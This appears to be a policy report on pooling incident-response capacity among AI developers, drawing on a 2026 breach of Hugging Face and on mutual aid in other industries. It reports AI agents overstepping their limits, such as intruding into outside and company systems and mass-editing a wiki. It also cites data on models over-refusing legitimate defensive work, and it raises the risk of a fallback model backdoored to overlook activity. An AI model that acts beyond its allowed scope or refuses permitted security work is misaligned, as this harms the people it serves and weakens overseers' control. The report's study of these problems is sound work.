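Outside responders have different habits and employers, so they may notice problems that a company's own staff no longer see. After its own team had contained the July attack, Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists to investigate the breach and review its policies. This was a sensible use of a second team because the investigators did not have to be ready on the Saturday.

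But outsiders are less independent if the company's staff choose which logs to send them, because both groups can then miss the same thing. In-house engineers may also leave a puzzling detail for the outside experts, who assume that someone inside has already explained it. The contract should give the outsiders direct access to the records and state which questions they are responsible for answering.

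A retained firm is also a shared crew, so the pooling calculation applies to it. A developer that pays for a retainer should ask how many other AI companies the firm serves and who would come first if they all called on the same day. A second retainer with a different firm is useful only if the two firms don't depend on the same few specialists.

### When the responders' own tools refuse

Responders increasingly rely on AI models, which can also fail them. In July, commercial models refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work, and Fortune (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

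Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. OpenAI confirms that this reconstruction was under way when the two companies' teams made contact.

The two Anthropic models were poor backups for each other because the same kind of safeguard blocked both. GLM-5.2 was a real backup because no such safeguard blocked it. A company choosing a backup should therefore consider what could stop its first tool from working and pick one that would still work in that case. A second commercial model might protect the company against an outage but not against a refusal.

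Refusals are common enough to plan for. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 legitimate requests made during a US student competition in which teams defend live systems from professional attackers. The model refused 12.2% of them, including 18.9% of those about incident response and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. If an investigation needs ten separate answers and the model refuses each request with a probability of 18.9%, the chance of getting all ten is 12%.

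Explaining the situation did not help. When the researchers removed statements such as "I'm on the blue team" from requests that the model had refused, its refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" mattered more. The model refused no requests to analyse logs, unlike at Hugging Face, where the logs were full of attack commands. Campbell suggests that providers should verify a defender's authority through the system instead of relying on what the defender types. A developer could ask its provider for that kind of access before an incident.

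Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco's security research group, argues in *The safety penalty* that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Bianco also argues that most organisations could not have switched at all, because they lack Hugging Face's experience of running open-weight models. Hugging Face has not said how long the change took, but it finished the analysis in hours, so the delay cannot have been very long. The claim about other organisations is more persuasive, since a hospital with no suitable hardware, for example, would have had to find some in the middle of an attack. Bianco recommends tracking how often a model refuses security work and using the results to plan a fallback.

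The spare model needs checking as well. SANS, which trains security staff, describes an unnamed company that survived a four-day attack by an AI agent. The company's team admitted it had never examined its open-weight fallback model for hidden behaviour. Someone could have trained such a model to overlook certain activity, and responders would have no time to find out during an incident.

AI developers may also have to investigate their own model. If they use that model to read the logs, or another trained in much the same way, it may misjudge the evidence for the same reason that the agent misbehaved. They need a model from a different developer, hosted on machines the agent could not have reached, and someone on the rota who knows how to start it. They should test it on logs from a real attack, because a model that reads ordinary server logs may still refuse to read those.

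## How other industries share response capacity

Two shared crews can serve six firms about as well as six separate crews if the firms rarely have emergencies at the same time. Other industries have tried sharing and have pooled four different things.

Some industries share information, such as warnings and data. Some share coordination through a central team that connects and advises responders but does little of the hands-on work. In mutual aid, firms lend one another staff or equipment in an emergency. A few industries jointly pay for a permanent crew with its own equipment.

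| What firms share | Who does the hands-on work | Who decides what to do | Main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Each firm's own staff | Each firm | DNS-OARC, for the internet's naming system |
| Coordination | Mostly each firm's own staff | Each firm, with advice | CERT Coordination Center |
| Staff on loan | The firm's own staff and borrowed ones | The borrower, but the lender decides whether to send anyone | US electricity companies |
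| Permanent crew with equipment | The shared crew, with the firm's staff | The firm, often under a government agency | Oil spill and well containment companies, nuclear equipment centres |

Firms can share response capacity for decades or for a single emergency. The Conficker Working Group, a volunteer coalition formed in 2009 to fight one computer worm, shared information and labour and coordinated its members' work without founding a permanent body.

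### Information without a response

The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into the numbers computers use to find them. In about 2002 Paul Vixie, founder of the nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium, planned a centre that would watch this system around the clock and coordinate the response to attacks on it. The centre, called DNS-OARC, opened in 2004 with money from his organisation and the US National Science Foundation (DNS-OARC, 2010).

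The centre never built the response function. Vixie took the blame for this in CircleID's *Perspectives on a DNS-CERT* (2010). He had expected new members to take 6 to 18 weeks to join, but they took 6 to 18 months. He also needed those members to help build the centre, and they were busy with other jobs. By 2010 it had about 50 members, a set of monitoring tools and a very large collection of data from the live internet.

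That is an achievement, and the centre managed it without authority over anyone. But eight years after Vixie drew up the plan, nobody had the job of answering an alert. He was campaigning for a new response team when he wrote this, so he had a reason to stress the gap, though not to blame himself for it.

### A centre that advises

The Morris worm spread on the evening of November 2, 1988. It clogged the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away. Two scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led the response, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. They checked the fixes that several universities were working out separately and passed them on. Then they proposed a permanent team, staffed at all hours, and by November 14 DARPA had set up the CERT Coordination Center.

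Setting up the centre took only 12 days because the agency that wanted it could also pay for it, and no group of companies had to agree on how to split the cost. The centre later grew to 250 people and a budget of $70 million, most of it from the US government.

The centre's director told Congress in *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia* that its staff had handled 260,000 incidents. One of the busiest days was May 4, 2000, when a self-spreading email called ILOVEYOU went round the world. By six that evening the centre had received more than 400 direct reports, covering over 420,000 machines.

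Staff of the CERT Coordination Center go to an affected site if asked, but they can't order a company to disconnect a machine or repair its software. They can put some pressure on software makers by publishing flaws. Under the centre's *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2000), they would normally publish any flaw 45 days after someone reported it, even if the software's maker had not fixed it.

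A centre like this depends on people trusting it with confidential information. *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that the security firm NGSS stopped working with the centre after learning that it gave paying sponsors early warning of flaws NGSS had found. The firm called this selling access. In March 2003, someone posted three unpublished warnings about flaws to a mailing list. Fisher (2003) reported in *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* that government and private organisations were reviewing how they handled such material.

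The centre has moved from handling emergencies towards research and training, and federal agencies now do much of the front-line work. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists, sees the spread of other teams as a success. If a single team served everyone, he says, "nobody would trust that team sufficiently". An international forum founded in 1990 came to link 313 teams in 68 countries. The original centre was still operating in 2026, sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

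### Borrowed line workers

American electricity companies lend one another crews to repair power lines. The scheme is voluntary and works through six regional groups, according to *Mutual Assistance 5 Things to Know* by the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electricity companies. Some city-owned and cooperative utilities take part too, though *Mutual Assistance Agreements* (Bonenberger, 2018) notes that they also have their own programmes. The borrower pays for the visiting crews and tells them where to work. Superstorm Sandy led to changes in the scheme, though no single disaster prompted its creation.

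Hurricane Sandy hit the US East Coast in October 2012 and cut off power to more than eight million customers. According to the Department of Energy (2013), about 67,000 people from 80 utilities came to help, and within two weeks workers had restored power to 99% of the customers who could receive it. No utility could have done this alone. The 99% figure excludes homes too badly damaged to reconnect.

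Sharing worked much less well in the days before the storm, when utilities might still need their own crews. Four days before landfall, Con Edison, which supplies New York City, asked other utilities for 1,800 line workers and got 32. Three days later it asked for 2,500 and got 171, according to Claims Journal's *Utilities Lack Personnel to Handle Next Storm* (2013). American Electric Power, which serves customers in 11 states, kept its crews at home until the storm had struck because nobody knew where it would go. Utilities lent generously once they knew they were safe, and Con Edison eventually used 5,600 borrowed workers and contractors.

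A New York state commission concluded that utilities did not have enough field workers for large storms. Utilities nationwide employed 61,000 line workers in June 2012, about 4% fewer than in 1999, while the number working for contractors had doubled since 2002. Claims Journal attributes this to years of cost-cutting and to regulators who wanted low prices. Mutual aid may have made the cuts easier. A consultant and former lineman told the magazine that utilities staffed for ordinary days and would rely on mutual aid for a hundred-year storm. If every member does this, there are fewer workers to share when a large storm comes.

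The industry changed its mutual aid system, although an Edison Electric Institute executive denied that it had failed, saying nobody had foreseen damage on that scale. It merged some regional groups and planned a standing committee on how to allocate crews, with a support team to coordinate them during storms. In September 2013 the Institute's board approved rules for a "National Response Event", an outage so large that several regional groups have to contribute. Once an event is declared, companies honour the promises they have already made, and all other available crews, including contractors, go into a common pool (Edison Electric Institute, 2014). At the higher of two levels, the industry allocates crews nationally, according to the Institute's *EEI Emergency Response Programs and Playbooks*.

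So even a system of volunteers needed a few permanent arrangements to decide who got help first. Edison Electric Institute's *From Superstorm Sandy to Today* reports that more than 10,000 workers, with crews from at least 21 states, joined the response when Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in 2017. Harvey was a different storm, so these figures can't show how much the new rules helped.

*Superstorm Sandy* (Stockton, 2016) gives two main reasons why lending people is harder after a cyberattack than after a storm. First, crews from the west coast could start work in New York because restringing a power line is much the same job everywhere, whereas the software that controls a grid varies a great deal from one utility to another. Second, every utility would be at risk in a nationwide attack, so chief executives might refuse to lend experts they could need the next day. American Electric Power had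 the same worry for a few days before Sandy, but utilities can tell who is in danger once a storm makes landfall, whereas an attacker can strike again.

Stockton suggests sorting repair tasks by how much local knowledge they need. Workers from other utilities could take the simpler ones, leaving the affected utility's own specialists free to repair the control systems. Around that time, the industry set up a cyber mutual assistance programme, which is also voluntary and requires members to sign a confidentiality agreement before they exchange help. No attack on the scale of Hurricane Sandy has yet tested the programme, so it is unclear whether companies that fear for their own systems would lend their staff.

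### Crews that wait for a spill

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. By June, an oil industry task force had concluded that nobody in industry or government could have dealt with a spill that size, according to MarineLink's *Marine Spill Response Corporation*. Twenty oil companies began planning a shared organisation, which became the Marine Spill Response Corporation in August 1990. In *Best Effort Response To Cleaning Up Oil Spills*, its president, Costello, described a five-year, $800 million programme with five regional centres.

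Companies that own, ship or receive oil pay a separate association, which funds the Corporation but cannot direct it. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Petroleum Industry Forms Oil Spill Response Organization* reported that nobody on the Corporation's board was to have ties to the oil industry or oil transport, and that the Corporation expected to work under the US Coast Guard in most spills. A member therefore can't easily hold back the response crew to make its own spill look smaller.

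The crew's largest test came in 2010, when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20. By July much of the Corporation's equipment was at work there, according to Claims Journal's *Big Oil Companies Plan $1 Billion Gulf Containment Project* (2010), so far less would have been available for a second large spill that summer. A more serious problem was that the crew's founders had tankers in mind, and a fleet that collects oil from the surface cannot close a well about 5,000 feet down. BP did not cap the well until July 15, nearly three months after the blowout.

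Six days later ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a second shared body, for stopping leaks from wells. They committed $1 billion and promised a system that could begin to move within 24 hours, according to ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico* (2010). But they expected full operation to take weeks, according to their *New Containment System Fact Sheet* (2010).

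The Marine Well Containment Company had the first version of its containment system ready in February 2011. A presentation by its chief executive, Massey (2011), lists ten member companies, each with an equal share and an equal vote. Massey (2011) told Congress in *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"* that these members had drilled about 70% of the Gulf's recent deepwater wells and that other operators could buy access one well at a time. The government still leads the response to an accident.

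The US nuclear industry shares equipment in a similar way. At Fukushima in March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors at once. A year later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare a three-stage response to a long loss of power, using first their installed systems, then portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally equipment from elsewhere. For the third stage, plant operators jointly set up centres in Memphis and Phoenix, which are supposed to get equipment to any US reactor within 24 hours. The spares are deliberately kept hundreds of miles away so that a flood that ruins a plant's own pumps will not reach them.

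These centres mainly supply hardware and transport rather than responders, because each plant's own staff must still run the reactor. This division of labour may be right for a machine that only its operators know well.

No disaster like those that prompted these two newer bodies has since occurred in the Gulf or at an American reactor. The evidence that they would work comes from tests and drills, so it is weaker than the evidence for borrowed line workers, who have responded to many storms.

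### The volunteers who fought Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, which its unknown author could command as a group. Every day the infected computers checked 250 internet addresses, generated by a formula, for new instructions. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could register the addresses first and leave the author with nowhere to post instructions. A security firm had just tried this against another network of hijacked computers, but it ran out of money after about two weeks and the criminals regained control.

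This time several organisations shared the work. A mailing list opened on January 28, 2009, for a small group, nearly all of whom knew one another. The core members met a week later in Atlanta, at a conference on DNS security. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes what followed. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, waived its fees for the addresses, which nobody had asked it to do before. By February 12, when Microsoft announced the group, the members had registered every address the worm would try in the next ten days.

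The author replied with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from April 1, spread over 116 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .cn), most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate, and some registries wanted court orders. On April 1 the group blocked all the addresses.

All but one of the members interviewed thought the group had at least partly succeeded in keeping the author from using the network for a major attack. They credited trust between people who had worked together before, ICANN's help, and decisions by consensus, which kept rival companies from feeling overruled. The group also stored its data at a university, Georgia Tech, instead of with any competitor.

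The group also made serious mistakes. In March its members failed to register two or three addresses, and more machines picked up the new version of the worm. Many of the volunteers had full-time jobs and little time to check lists twice. Nobody could assign them work. One said that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because people would have quit.

The work also lasted longer than the group had planned for. Members never started one job, related to the worm's encryption, that would have taken at least six months, because they did not expect to be together that long. Many burned out. At least five million computers were still infected when the study appeared, and nobody had identified the worm's author. Other criminals faced less resistance while the experts were busy. One member thought that Zeus, another piece of malicious software, grew so big partly because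 "we were all working on Conficker".

None of these people recommended a permanent response organisation for all threats. They thought that each threat was different, that competition between groups was useful, and that the next emergency would need some of the same people and some new ones. They wanted lasting support for temporary groups, in the form of secure mailing lists, a neutral place for data, ways to vet newcomers in advance and a few paid staff. Suggestions for the number of staff ranged from two or three to four or five, who would manage the project and do daily chores such as checking lists. This comes close to a core-and-reserve team, except that the core would do administration and leave most of the expert work to volunteers.

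The study is based on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed a draft, so its account of the group is probably a little too favourable. But the members insisted on including the failures, and some doubted that paid staff would have prevented the March errors.

### One worm, two conclusions

In February 2010, ICANN proposed a permanent DNS response team with 15 staff, at a cost of $4.2 million a year. It argued that the Conficker worm had shown the need for such a team. The companies that run the main address endings disagreed, arguing that existing cooperation had worked against Conficker, according to the Berkman Center's *Accountability and Transparency at ICANN* (2010).

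The coalition's record partly supported both sides. It had stopped the worm's author from sending it commands, but had worn out its members on a single threat. When the Rendon Group asked whether the same people could have handled two such worms at once, one said they would have found a way and another said there was no chance. A coalition's record on one emergency is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle two at once.

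The proposal also had other problems. ICANN's chief executive told governments that the system could stop at any moment but published no data to support this, and many experts thought he was exaggerating. Others objected that ICANN coordinates policy and should not run operations. The plan did not make clear who would control the team after its first years. One person told the Berkman Center that it felt "like a land grab", and another that ICANN's handling had killed an idea with real merit. Vixie, who wanted the team, warned that people who run the DNS fiercely resist anything that looks like central control.

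### What made firms pay

Industries set up most of these bodies in response to disasters. The oil companies began planning their spill crew more than a year before Congress passed a law on the subject, and they announced the well containment system within a week of the Macondo well being capped. But memories of a disaster fade, and members have to pay for a permanent crew every year.

In the oil industry, a legal duty gives companies a reason to keep funding shared spill response. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires companies that carry oil in US coastal waters to contract for the resources to handle a worst-case spill, according to Environmental Expert's *Marine Spill Response Corporation*. Members of the association that funds the Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC) may name MSRC in the response plans they need, according to its *Partner with MSRC*, so a company that stopped paying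 would have to find another way to comply.

The Gulf drillers had an even more direct reason, because they needed permits. Massey told Congress in April 2011 that regulators had begun issuing them to companies that relied on the new system. ExxonMobil says that the containment company worked with regulators so that the system would allow new permits. The ten members shared a cost of about $1 billion, an average of $100 million each, which is easier to approve if the alternative is not drilling.

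Shared liability seems to have been less effective. Since 1975 US law has made all reactor operators contribute if one has an accident that costs more than its own insurance covers. This gave them a financial interest in one another's safety, but they built the two equipment centres more than 35 years later, after Fukushima and a regulator's order. Liability may have made them readier to cooperate, but it did not produce the centres on its own. Insurers had no obvious part in founding any of these bodies. After Sandy, Con Edison sought to recover about $593 million from insurance, its customers and the federal government, but that money was for a response that had already happened.

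The electricity companies lend workers without a legal duty to do so, because each expects to need help some day and none could justify paying for enough crews of its own. Stockton points out that regulators and shareholders would be unlikely to approve that expense for so rare an event. The DNS volunteers prevented a disaster, and a successful ad hoc response like theirs can remove the pressure to build something that would make the next response easier. They also had no legal duty, and no government agency was ready to pay as DARPA had.

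These are only a few cases, and industries that built nothing after a disaster are harder to find and study. Still, the pattern is suggestive. Where companies themselves have paid for a permanent crew, they needed it, or something like it, to keep operating.

### The conditions for each form

Each form worked under particular conditions, and the more firms shared, the more conditions there were.

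| Form | What it needed | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Members who trust the body with their data, and staff to collect it | New members took up to 18 months to join DNS-OARC |
| Coordination | Steady funding, and fair treatment of everyone who supplies secrets | A firm left over early warnings to sponsors |
| Staff on loan | Lenders who are out of danger, tasks that visitors already know, and rules for sharing scarce crews | Con Edison asked for 1,800 workers and got 32 |
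| Permanent crew | A lasting reason to pay, compatible equipment, and a task defined broadly enough | The spill crew could not close a well |
| Ad hoc coalition | People who already know one another, and an emergency short enough for volunteers | Missed addresses and burnout |

Companies sometimes had to make equipment compatible before they could share it. The oil companies designed adapters to fit any operator's wells in the Gulf, and nuclear plants installed standard connections for the shared pumps and generators. Without this work, a visiting crew could arrive on time with a pump that doesn't fit. Both industries paid for it before an accident.

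Physical tasks suit outsiders because they can see what has broken and know when they have fixed it. The Conficker response shows that outsiders can sometimes do digital work too. Once researchers had worked out the formula for generating the addresses, registering them was the same job for every registry and did not require access to anyone's computers. The coalition made little progress on cleaning the infected machines, which did require such access.

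A shared response also needs someone in charge. The Coast Guard directs most large spill responses, and a utility directs the crews it borrows. The Conficker group had no such leader and relied on goodwill, which worked for a while, but its members later recommended a leadership team with a formal way of making decisions.

Finally, helpers need legal protection, because they could otherwise be held liable for damage from someone else's incident. Utilities' agreements typically make the borrower responsible for claims against the crews it borrows. Under US law, a responder who follows the official plan for an oil spill is generally not liable for damage that results from the work, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, injury and death. The Conficker volunteers had much less protection. Some worried that competition law might forbid rivals to cooperate so closely. Rodney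 Joffe, who came to lead the group, complained that defenders had been unable to release software to disable the worm because a law prohibited running programs on other people's computers without permission.

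## What a shared response body for AI developers could do

AI developers already have several shared bodies. Most exchange information or write guidance, and none appears to have staff who could help a member contain an incident.

The Frontier Model Forum, founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023, is the closest to the developers. Its March 2025 sharing agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal models or tamper with them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving their incident response plans. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples.

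The third category includes a model's ability to act on its own, so a member could probably use the agreement to warn the others about an agent that had left its test environment. But the warning would be voluntary, and the agreement doesn't provide anyone to respond.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives a company's own responders sample playbooks and a table of responsibilities. In the table, an engineer takes a model offline and the incident commander is accountable for the decision. All six playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data, so a company would have to write its own playbook for an agent that strays from its task without an attacker's involvement.

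Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has an AI security incident response team and the older CERT Coordination Center. Like the older team, the AI team can probably advise a company but not give it orders. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May, covered the university's work on recording incidents, work funded by the US Department of War.

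The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned three federal bodies to set it up, to share information about threats to AI security. In February 2026 a senior CISA official called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

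In its autumn 2026 workshop report, NIST announced a "community of interest" whose members would exchange lessons and might hold tabletop exercises. A separate task group would bring together organisations that develop and test highly capable agents. MeriTalk notes that NIST set no deadlines for any of this.

Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026, comes closer to a joint technical team. Engineers from industry and government check reports of software flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them, according to a White House official cited in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The clearinghouse discloses the flaws through a Carnegie Mellon platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle suggests that people from different organisations can do technical work together, but repairing widely used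 software is less sensitive than working inside a developer during an incident.

| Body | State in 2026 | Main work | Can it act during an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | Sharing between six companies | No, though members can warn one another |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Operating | Guidance and playbooks | No |
| Carnegie Mellon's AI team | Operating | Advice and coordination on AI security | Probably only as an adviser |
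| AI-ISAC | Planned, with no date in February | Sharing threat information | Not under the plan |
| NIST's community of interest | Planned, with no deadline | Lessons and exercises | No |
| Gold Eagle | Announced in July | Checking and fixing software flaws | Only by fixing flaws |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing of models and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. These planned tasks do not include responding to incidents.

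### Why companies might do too little on their own

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and neglected their ability to respond together when prevention fails. The first premise is that even 99% reliable prevention will sometimes fail, which few people would dispute after the events of 2026.

The second is that no single organisation controls everything a response may need. In July, OpenAI could stop its agents, but only Hugging Face could rebuild its own machines. A worse incident might also involve a cloud provider, a power company and several government agencies.

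The third premise is that a company that prepares for joint emergencies pays the whole cost, while the benefits spread across the industry and the public. As a hypothetical example, suppose a shared emergency desk costs $3 million a year and is worth $1 million a year to each of six developers. The total benefit is $6 million, but no developer would pay for the desk alone. If they split the bill, each pays $500,000 and gains $500,000 overall. But each would gain more if the other five paid and it received the warnings free, so the desk may never be set up.

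This argument is convincing for warnings and lessons, which help companies that did not pay for them. Anthropic, for example, found its three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. The argument is less convincing for containment inside a company. A developer that stops its own agent quickly avoids lawsuits, lost training time and embarrassment, so it already has good reasons to pay for containment. Mengesha does not measure how much developers spend on warnings and lessons or on containment, and the size of the shortfall is unknown.

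A shared body is also easier to fund by subscription if it can refuse to help those who haven't paid. A technical crew can limit its work to subscribers, which discourages free riding. An emergency desk that did the same would be of little use, because the victim of an incident is often not a member. The emergency desk may therefore be the hardest kind of shared capacity to fund by subscription, even though it is the cheapest.

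Mengesha adds that companies cooperate less when they don't know what others will do. In experiments modelled on climate change, players stopped contributing enough to prevent a disaster when they were unsure how much was needed, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Six developers whose staff already exchange information might do better, but each could still decide against a costly pause if it expected its rivals to carry on.

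The last premise is that learning mainly from experience is too risky for the industry. Nuclear and health agencies developed their procedures over decades, but an AI incident could be both faster and more severe than earlier ones. This is a reason to prepare now, but it also means nobody knows exactly which incidents to prepare for.

These premises support some standing arrangement between companies, though not necessarily a standing crew. Mengesha proposes a registry. An independent panel would choose scenarios and a public authority would publish them. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure companies and agencies would each file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps, such as two companies that each expect the other to warn a victim.

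A minimal shared response body needs only scenarios, willing participants, someone to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out. The proposal includes financial penalties for failing to act, but an unannounced phone call at the weekend would be a simpler way to test whether a company can carry out its plan.

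### Procedures and a coordinator

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from research on disasters. Tomer Simon works at Microsoft Security and previously studied how people communicate during emergencies. Most of the paper is about the agents' behaviour, but one section argues that the organisations responsible for them also failed to coordinate.

The evidence comes from the July incident and an earlier one, in which OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a little-used public wiki. The public learned of both late. OpenAI acknowledged that there was no agreed standard for when to disclose such behaviour, then proposed its own. Simon objects that a standard one company sets for itself does not bind the other companies an incident affects. Outsiders also depend on OpenAI for most of the evidence.

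Simon recommends that independent responders agree on a procedure beforehand, as Israeli and Jordanian emergency services did for a simulated earthquake. The procedure would define a reportable incident, preserve the evidence and set terms for outside access. A designated authority would coordinate the response, and companies and public bodies would have permanent arrangements with each other.

The earthquake work shows that rescue teams with different employers and governments can agree on such a procedure. It doesn't show how much time a coordinator would save at an AI developer. Simon reports that a rescue team using social media found about 95% of the simulated casualties, against 86% for a team using conventional methods, but that comparison tests a communication tool rather than a coordinator. Most of the recommendations concern disclosure and investigation, which can begin after responders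 have stopped the agents.

### Whether a shared desk would have helped in July

Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated the same agents separately until July 20. Connecting such investigations is a job for a coordinator. SC Media's *One report, many missions* makes this point about ordinary cyberattacks, which often can't be recognised as a campaign until someone combines what several victims have seen. In July, a shared response body could have asked every developer whether it had been running hacking tests on the weekend of the breach, and passed on any server names Hugging Face had found.

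A shared response body could not have prevented the breach, which was over before Hugging Face announced it on July 16. But OpenAI's tests were still running. If a call that day had persuaded the company to stop them, the agents would not have intruded into OpenAI's own systems nearly three days later, on July 19.

That is a substantial gain from one phone call, but it would have depended on who answered. OpenAI's on-call staff had already looked at the test in June and advised against stopping it. They might have given the desk the same assurance, especially if the question was vague. A server name would have been much harder to dismiss, but Hugging Face has not disclosed when it found OpenAI's.

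The two companies could not have relied on reporting laws to make the connection. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials judged the incident to be below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The companies began their own joint investigation only after establishing the link, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*.

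A contact list would have helped less in Australia. When OpenAI finally reported the breach there, it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The right telephone number could have saved at most one of the 84 days, because OpenAI first had to decide to report the breach.

In a fast incident, though, a day is a long time, and even specialists can be hard to reach. In May 2026 a researcher found cloud access keys belonging to CISA in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that nine of his warning emails went unanswered and that CISA learned of the problem from a journalist. CISA then had to write a playbook during the incident. CISA and its allies now advise software suppliers to acknowledge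 a report within two or three business days, which is reasonable for a product flaw but far too slow for an agent that is still active.

### Rivals inside one another's systems

No developer will want a competitor's engineers reading its training code, but a shared investigation team that can't see the code or the model's weights may be unable to explain what an agent did. This is a serious objection to joint investigation, though it matters much less for a shared contact desk, which needs only phone numbers and a few facts about the incident.

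Responders could also be outside evaluators instead of staff from rival developers. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed the July incident, OpenAI could redact confidential information and, Simon notes, limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Evaluators who already have such access could help during an incident without negotiating terms first, if their contracts allow it. They might then have to stay out of the later review, since they would be judging their own work.

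*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes sending reports through a government clearinghouse to standing groups of specialists, with separate groups for hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Developers' staff would rotate through the groups but withdraw from cases involving their own employer. An engineer may be just as biased about a competitor, though, so for an incident at OpenAI, a group might also have to exclude staff from Anthropic and Google and rely on academics and government specialists.

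Many response tasks also take place outside the developer. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, someone has to search its machines and cancel stolen access, which doesn't require the model's weights.

### Antitrust, liability and the duty to report

Lawyers have warned that coordination between the largest AI developers could count as restricting output, in breach of US competition law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's policy chief thought none was necessary, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

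The antitrust risk depends on what the shared body does. A warning about stolen credentials leaves every company free to keep training, but if six developers agreed to pause because of an incident at one, they would be restricting output together, however good their reasons. A shared body should therefore pass on the facts and let each company decide whether to pause. If all the companies have the same flaw, however, the first to pause may fall behind the others. An antitrust exemption limited to emergencies would be most useful in that case.

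Liability is a more ordinary obstacle, and in some respects it has grown. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the US government's new forum for companies that run critical infrastructure lacks the liability protection that let executives discuss incidents candidly in its predecessor. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the planned AI-ISAC depends heavily on voluntary cooperation under a 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress has been renewing for months at a time. In February, FDD (2026), another think tank, reported that the House of Representatives had approved an extension to September 30, and FDD called for a long-term renewal. Companies will hesitate to set up a permanent body if its legal protection may lapse within the year.

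The Frontier Model Forum raises the related problem that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. For example, if a desk calls a company to say that its agent may have broken into a hospital, California's reporting deadline could start running from that call, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not answer.

Exempting such calls from the reporting rules would let a company avoid its duties by sending everything through the desk. It would be better to keep the reporting duty and limit how regulators may use what a company says while responders are still working. Australia's review of the June breach recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. The government accepted the recommendations, but its announcement did not include limits on the use of such reports, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And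 Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

### Companies outside the group, and those that run it

The Forum's six sharing members do not include Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, or Z.ai, the Chinese company whose model was Hugging Face's most useful tool for investigating it. A body limited to the largest American developers would have left out both companies.

Chinese developers have particular reason to stay away. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. A Chinese company would be unwise to send the Forum a candid account of its security failures. A university might be a more neutral host, although the Department of War funds Carnegie Mellon's work, which could deter Chinese companies there too.

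American companies don't agree with each other either. Nvidia launched its own Open Secure AI Alliance in July without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, although his company, Meta, belongs to the Forum.

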